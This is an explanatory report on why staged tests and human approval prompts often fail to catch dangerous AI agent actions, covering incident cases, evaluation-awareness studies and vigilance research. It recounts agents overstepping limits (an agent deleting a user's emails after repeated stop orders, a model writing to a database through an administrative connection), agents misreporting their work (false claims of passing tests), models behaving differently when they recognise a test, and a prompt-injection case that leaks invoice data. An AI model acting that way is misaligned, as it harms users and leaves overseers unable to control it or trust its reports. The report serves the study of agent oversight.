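Cutting staging off from production limits the damage an agent can do during a test but also makes the test less realistic. The staging environment usually holds less data, serves no customers and gives the agent weaker credentials. An agent can therefore pass every supervised test and still fail soon after release.

### Summer Yue's two inboxes

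Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, ran into this problem in February 2026. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home to suggest which emails to archive or delete. It had worked on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue then asked the agent to check her real inbox too and suggest what to remove, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. One of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that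 was not on a keep list.

Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The agent later admitted that it had broken her instruction, apologised, and saved a rule that it must get approval in future.

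The model behind any such agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's instructions, the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the space runs out, the program around the model replaces older text with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox.

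The researcher was not certain that compaction fully explained the incident. She had previously removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, but thought she might have missed one. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds that the agent may have reverted to its behaviour in the toy inbox. But if compaction was the cause, the toy inbox could not have revealed the fault, because it was too small to fill the context window. In that case, the chance of the fault showing up in staging, $P(S)$, was close to zero, and more weeks of the same test would not have raised it.

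Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that an instruction given only in the chat would almost certainly be forgotten eventually, whereas OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. But a saved rule may still fail, as PocketOS's written instructions did.

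### What else changes after release

A long session can trigger compaction even when the data are small, because every command and result takes up space in the context window. Ten-minute tests therefore reveal little about how an agent behaves in its third hour of work. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after a series of incidents, and now argues that tests should match real use in session length as well as in the mix of tasks.

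Real users also send things that no tester thought of. A customer may attach the wrong form, ask for two contradictory things in one message, or forward an email that contains instructions to the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that testing cannot cover every sequence of actions, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that thorough tests of long tasks cost more than most organisations can afford.

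Production permissions can be looser or stricter than staging permissions. If the agent's staging credentials do not allow deletion, a bad delete command fails harmlessly and the team may never notice that the agent tried it. If production is stricter, the agent will be blocked from actions that staging allowed, and may look for a way around the restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, describes a simulated task in which a user asked the model to add fake users to a staging workspace. The normal route was blocked, so the model used an administrative connection to write them straight into the database. A developer who checked only that the users existed would have counted this as a success.

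Finally, the agent may have no supervisor in production. A developer who types "wrong folder" halfway through a test has helped the agent pass it, so the result reflects the work of both. If the agent works alone after release, it will keep going in the wrong folder.

### How much a series of clean runs proves

Even if staging matched production perfectly, a series of clean runs would leave some doubt about the failure rate. Suppose that an agent fails in a share $p$ of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is then

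$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes $n$ staged runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, $n$ clean runs would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The true rate may be much lower, but a clean record of that length isn't enough to establish it.

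After 100 staged runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that does 500 runs a day in production would fail about five times a day.

| Clean runs in staging | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows at 500 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 5 a day |
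| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 a day |
| 45,000 | 0.007% | 1 a month |

A team may be able to tolerate five clumsy replies to customers a day, but not five deleted databases. Few teams can watch 45,000 runs, so a clean record in staging will rarely be enough by itself when the possible failures are severe.

Some serious faults are so rare that an ordinary test can easily miss them. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, an automatic monitor flagged 34 responses, or 0.063%, for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, a team that ran 300 tasks would have about an 83% chance of seeing no such case, and it would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In production, at 500 tasks a day, one would occur roughly every three days.

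### What weakens the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the agent's production work. Yue's weeks of testing sampled only work on a small toy inbox, so they put no upper limit on the agent's failure rate with large inboxes.

Similar test cases cause a milder version of the same problem. If a team reaches 300 runs by repeating ten tasks thirty times each, the repeats help to reveal faults that occur at random on those tasks. But if a fault depends on the kind of task, the team has effectively tried only ten cases, and the bound is about 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because $3/n$ is too rough for so few runs.) To lower the bound, the team would need more varied tasks rather than more repeats.

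Supervisors' corrections can also make an agent look more reliable in staging than it would be alone. If a developer stepped in during 12 of 300 runs and all 300 ended well, the agent might have failed in 12 runs, or 4%, without help. Leaving those 12 out of the count would also be misleading, because they are probably the hardest cases. If nobody will be there to correct the agent in production, the team should count each necessary correction as a failure.

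A team also has to notice a failure before it can count it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one of these, the agent reported converting a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. At a rate of 2%, a team would expect about six such sessions in 300, and could record all six as clean if it relied on the agents' own summaries.

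The team also has to restart the count when it changes the agent in a way that could affect its behaviour. A new model may well be better, but the 300 clean runs were done with the old one.

### Whether agents know that they are in a test

An agent may also behave differently in staging because the model recognises that it is being tested. It might be more careful because it expects someone to check the result, or less careful because it assumes nothing real is at stake.

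Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which records in a mixture came from tests and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

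But a model that can answer this question may not think about it while it works. How often models mention a test in their reasoning varies widely with the test. GPT-6 Astra did so in 41% to 51% of samples when the research organisation Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage, but in only 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. These figures probably understate how often models recognise a test, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that they can do so without mentioning it. Still, the figures suggest that models are less likely to recognise a staging environment as a test if it looks like everyday work than if it is an elaborate scenario designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

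Several results suggest that recognising a test does little to change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

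*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in safety tests with their choices in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the rate in opposite directions. An agent's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. Results in staging can also overstate the danger as well as understate it.

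More recent evidence points to a larger effect in at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

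Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that this recognition had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how to adjust the test results.

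The effect of recognising a test seems to depend on the model and the test, so we can't conclude that agents generally behave better when they recognise one, or that recognition is harmless. Nor can a team assume that a reassuring result for last year's model applies to its successor. A team can check by giving the agent the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. If the failure rate changes, the staging results are a poor guide to production. If it doesn't, some doubt remains, because the agent may have recognised the test in both cases.

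Agents can also mistake the real world for a simulation. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while they were acting on the real internet. An agent that is careless in staging because it thinks nothing is real could be just as careless in production.

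### Realistic data and deliberate faults

The team should test the agent on a full-size copy of the real inbox rather than a toy one. It should replace names and other personal details, but keep the volume, duplicates, broken attachments and messages that nobody can classify. It should also run sessions as long as the real ones, and as many at once as production will have. To check for Yue's problem, a developer can tell the agent at the start to delete nothing, give it enough material to trigger compaction, and see whether it still obeys.

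Even a realistic copy may run smoothly for weeks, so the team should also introduce faults deliberately. It can let a password expire halfway through a task, remove a file the agent needs, or make a service refuse a request. OpenAI runs a similar test by starting its models at a point where they have just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards. But a team that tested only smooth runs would have missed this behaviour, and blocked agents caused several of the incidents of 2026.

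Past failures are a good source of such tests. OpenAI turned incidents with its long-running model into tests and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in production.

### Runs in which the supervisor does not help

If the agent will work alone after release, it should also work alone in some of the tests. The supervisor still watches and stops anything that could cause real damage, but gives no hints and answers no questions. They note each point where they would have stepped in, so the team can later see whether the agent recovered by itself.

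These runs also show what the agent does when it asks for permission and nobody replies. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user before taking certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A supervisor who promptly answers every question in staging would not see this behaviour.

### Replay and shadow operation

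One way to make tests more like production, without letting the agent affect it, is to replay past work. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response and has the new model write another. When it tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks this way, another AI model simulated the results of tool calls so that they couldn't affect real systems. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

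The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of changes in error rates 92% of the time. That helps a team decide whether a new model is better than the old one, but it does not guarantee that the predicted failure rate is accurate. The coding replay also covered only the last turn of each task, so it could miss problems that build up over a long session.

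In shadow operation, the agent receives live work and proposes what it would do, while people or the existing system do the actual work. An agent for customer refunds, for example, could propose a decision on each of the day's claims without being able to pay any of them. The team then compares the agent's proposals with the actual decisions. Ideally, people should make their own decisions before seeing the agent's proposals, or they may copy them.

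Yue had asked for something very similar, suggestions without action, but only her instruction kept the agent from acting. If the agent had been given read-only access to the inbox, it could have lost the instruction without deleting anything. The team would have found out about compaction from a strange list of proposals or a series of refused commands.

Shadow operation works best when a task needs only one decision. In a longer task, the agent's second step depends on the result of its first, but the first step was never carried out. The team can simulate the result, but each simulated step makes the test less like production.

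### Releasing to a small share of the work

Eventually the agent has to act on real work, and the team can start with a small part of it. OpenAI first allowed only limited internal use of GPT-6 Astra, then made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

If the agent from the earlier example gets 5% of the 500 daily runs and its true failure rate is 1%, it will fail about once every four days instead of five times a day. With 25 runs a day, people can check every result, so they are less likely to record a failure as a success. After 12 days the team has 300 runs from production, a much better basis for the rule of three than 300 runs on a copy. It can then raise the agent's share in steps, according to release criteria it set in advance, and go back to the old system if failures appear.

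The team should choose those 25 runs at random. If the agent gets the easy cases first, the results will look good until it reaches the hard ones. A twelve-day test may also miss the end of the month, when the workload and the kinds of request can change.

Giving the agent only a small share of production work reduces the number of failures, but not the harm each can do. PocketOS lost its database to a single command. The team should therefore start with tasks whose effects it can undo, though a good record on those tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the others.

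## How often people notice a dangerous action

A dangerous action can get through even a realistic staged test if the supervisor doesn't notice it. When Anthropic measured how well people do at approval prompts, most approved a command that should have alarmed them. People should have their best chance of noticing a dangerous action at these prompts, when the agent is waiting for their answer.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

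*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran before it replaced most approval prompts with an automatic check by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

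The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. With so many testers, chance is unlikely to have shifted their rate by more than about two percentage points.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention to repeated prompts is called approval fatigue. The check's catch rate did not change with session length.

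Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Frequent breaks might keep the share of dangerous commands that supervisors catch near 17%, but they would still approve about five out of six.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose at random when each tester saw the command, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose. Testers who clicked without reading may have got through more prompts, in which case they would be overrepresented in the late group and fatigue would account for less of the fall.

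### How the study may differ from real work

The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which probably lowered the catch rate. They also knew the project less well than its developers would, and someone who built a system might recognise the name of the live database in a command that looks routine to a stranger. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart caption. Any who rarely used shell commands may have read the prompt without understanding the danger.

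Other features probably raised the catch rate. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the worst commands in real incidents often looked reasonable. Grigorev, for example, lost his database to a plan that had seemed logical to him. People also miss more of what they rarely see, and one dangerous command per session is probably far more than most developers see at work.

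Because the experiment tested each person with only one command, it cannot show whether a few people read every prompt or everyone reads only some of them. If a few people do read every prompt, a team could find them and have them supervise the agents. The testers also had no chance to learn from a mistake. A developer who has lost a database may read more closely afterwards, although in Wu's survey the developers who knew of incidents were no more careful.

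Anthropic published the result a week before changing a default in a product it sells, and the result supported the change. Anthropic therefore had an interest in humans scoring low and the check scoring high. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which limits how much this interest could have affected the 13.6%, but it could have affected the 89% more. The check is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and if the planted commands came from those categories, it would have caught them easily. Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

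Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the check was better than constantly asking people, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim that the check stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action the user had not explicitly requested that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. Among those with the automatic check, 2.4% did. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions, they can't be used to calculate how often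 people catch a dangerous action. They do suggest that people sometimes fail to stop serious harm even when they have something to lose.

The catch rate in a team's own staging environment could be well above or below 13.6%. But it would have to be almost four times as high for people to stop even half of the dangerous commands, and the study's artificial setting probably doesn't account for a gap that large.

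Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This may be sensible despite the experiment, because sitting down to examine one important change is different from answering a sixtieth prompt.

### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, and that may be true, but a careful person would also approve most prompts because most commands are harmless.

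Let $d$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the supervisor's catch rate, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. The share of all prompts they refuse is then

$$r = dc + (1-d)f$$

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that supervisors refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy approach. A supervisor who catches every dangerous command refuses 3.1% of all prompts, while one who catches none refuses 3.0%. Both approve about 97% and differ only in how they respond to the dangerous prompts, which is what the experiment measured.

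Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude asks them to approve one. This shows that users are willing to object. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files, so the gap may have little to do with attention.

Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped checking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules had the same effect in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Running without prompts can be reasonable in a sealed test environment, but the prompts are then no longer a safeguard there.

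### Attention over a long watch

Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War. British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more as their shift went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the task called the clock test. Participants watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps and had to report an occasional double step.

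According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, the accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. The same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, appeared in many later experiments. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

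People also catch fewer signals when harmless events come faster, so someone watching an agent that takes many routine steps a minute may miss more. But following an agent is more complex than watching a clock, and the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others with 6 to 36 sources of signals, it hardly declined over several hours, although the observers still missed some signals.

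The fall in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, is much steeper than the fall in Mackworth's, so time on watch is probably not the only cause. Habit may be another. Mackworth's participants responded only when they saw a signal, while a person at an approval prompt has to respond every time and nearly always gives the same answer. In some search experiments, people pressed the usual key too quickly and corrected themselves when they had the chance. A developer who approves a deletion too quickly may not be able to correct the mistake.

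### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even early in a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made the effect widely known in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have since raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making the target rarer.

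Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, a loss of *sensitivity*. Or they may see as well as before but demand more evidence before they report a target, a shift in their *criterion*. In the standard model, a person with sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $k$ has these chances of raising an alarm:

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{dangerous}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-k\right), \qquad P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-k\right)$$

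where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration, take a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2, which is fairly good, and vary only the criterion:

| Criterion $k$ | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% |

A supervisor who catches 16% of dangerous commands may therefore be able to recognise the rest, but may have learned that almost every alarm is false and stopped raising alarms. It is unclear whether this happened to Anthropic's testers, because the calculation also requires the share of harmless commands they refused.

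Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no reliable change. A stricter criterion also often explains the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch, though sensitivity can fall too when the task is very demanding. If supervisors miss dangerous commands because their criterion is too strict, teaching them what such commands look like will not help much, because they can already recognize them.

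The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may exaggerate the shift in workplaces with little feedback. Approval prompts may be closer to the experiments, because each time a developer approves a command and nothing breaks, they learn that approving was fine.

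Even experts making decisions with real stakes miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session. The rates are uncertain because there were only 50 cancers, but indifference is unlikely to explain the misses in the clinic.

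Very rare targets may be even harder to notice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Serious misbehaviour by agents can be that rare, as it was in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. The 27% doesn't carry over directly, because judging a command is a different task from spotting an illegal item. But a supervisor who sees one dangerous command in 2,000 will probably do worse than one who sees one in every session.

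Some psychologists give attention a larger role. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. This may be partly compatible with a stricter criterion for raising an alarm, because a person who isn't looking raises few alarms, correct or false. Breaks should help a supervisor whose mind wanders, but may do little for one who has come to expect that nothing is wrong.

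### Complacency and the Tempe crash

Supervisors may also check an automated system less than they should because it usually works, a tendency researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Many developers supervise agents under these conditions, doing other work while the agent runs.

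The problem can arise even when watching is a person's main job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was paying an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

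The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over, but alerted her only after that second. The operator had looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

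The operator was trained and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On her previous lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not. A team should therefore be wary of judging its supervisors' attention by their own accounts.

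Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. In the few checks it made, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

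The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed. The operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, so the crash does not show how often a conscientious supervisor stops paying attention. But the NTSB considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and concluded from decades of research that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

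The operator was on the loop, like a developer who watches an agent live. Approval prompts protect a distracted developer better, but the developer may still return and click "allow" without reading the prompt.

In the research that the NTSB reviewed, people were also worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A more reliable agent can still be safer overall. If an agent improves from 100 dangerous actions in 10,000 to 10, while its supervisor's catch rate drops from 50% to 20%, the number that get through falls from 50 to 8. But the supervisor now stops only 2 dangerous actions instead of 50, so the team depends almost entirely on the agent's reliability and on other safeguards.

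### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

A supervisor also needs the skill to understand what they see, and may lose it if the agent does all the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a system takes over more work, its operators lose practice and awareness of what it is doing, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who no longer writes database code may read a dangerous command carefully and still approve it.

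Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies in which people who used AI extensively thought less critically, lost skills or relied on it too much. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, and complaints from developers that supervising agents is mind-numbing.

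These findings make it plausible that supervisors lose skill, but most concern people who used AI for their own tasks. An essay writer's brain activity, for example, is weak evidence of how well a developer can spot a bad command. The fall in Anthropic's experiment can't show whether supervisors lose skill either, because it happened within single sessions, too quickly for anyone to forget how to code. A direct test would measure how often supervisors catch comparable faults before and after months of work with agents, and compare them with developers who had kept writing code themselves.

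Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These points are reasonable, but some adaptation is likely. A developer who has supervised an agent for months may know its most common mistakes much better than a newcomer does, even if their own coding has become rusty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI, which seems a sensible precaution while the extent of the skill loss is unknown.

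Mitchell and colleagues' most worrying suggestion, and their most speculative, is that training agents on people's approvals could create a feedback loop. If tired people approve whatever looks fluent, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then find it even harder to notice problems, and their approvals would become a still worse guide for training. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim that anyone has observed this loop. A company could look for it by having independent reviewers re-examine a sample of approved actions before training on the approvals. If the reviewers often disagreed, the company would have reason not to train on the approvals.

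## What the supervisor needs to see

A supervisor who reads every prompt and knows the code well can still approve a harmful action if the screen doesn't show what makes it harmful.

### How a careful person approves a harmful action

A supervisor cannot always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete a program's generated files and rebuild the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only the generated files, which the next build recreates, but in another they delete the source code and its version history. The command is the same in both projects, so the supervisor has to open the Makefile to tell them apart.

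Whether an action is harmful can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note that lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allowed it to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong. But the file contains the data that the user wanted to hold back. To recognize the problem and refuse, the supervisor has to know what is in the file and remember the original restriction.

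Finally, the agent's account of its work may be wrong. In a session studied by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to an older version, as the new one had not started yet. A supervisor who believed the report might have approved the next step before the fix was running.

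### How far to trust the agent's report

Such mistakes are common. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from coding sessions collected by Baumann's team against the record of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. Some of these claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the tasks failed.

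The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated the agent's success. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". The report was more convincing because the tests really had passed.

Reports also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions from the same collection. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to be short, so leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, but the reader can't tell whether the omitted actions were harmless.

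Agents made some claims that none of their actions supported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. Also, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the types of action and their order, but the result suggests that a report matching the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

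Errors can also enter when agents work as a team. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the agents it delegates parts of a task to, without verifying them.

### Uninformative prompts in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 158 of them the agent had done actual harm, and the others described attacks or weaknesses.

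Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 reports. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about that kind of command. One line saying which word would change in which file would have been more informative. Short commands can be just as opaque. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving all the code in setup.py, which the command doesn't show.

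In another 80 or so reports (the categories overlap), the user had let the agent run without asking for permission. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, because people gain little from reading a prompt that doesn't tell them whether the command is safe. Clearer prompts might therefore slow the decline in attention as prompts repeat. But public reports cannot show how many of these users would have kept clearer prompts on, and some people simply want the agent to work faster.

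Users also cannot count on the agent to tell them when something has gone wrong. In 68% of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

### Three studies of people checking a trace

An obvious remedy is to show people everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

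In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Many still ended up with wrong results:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
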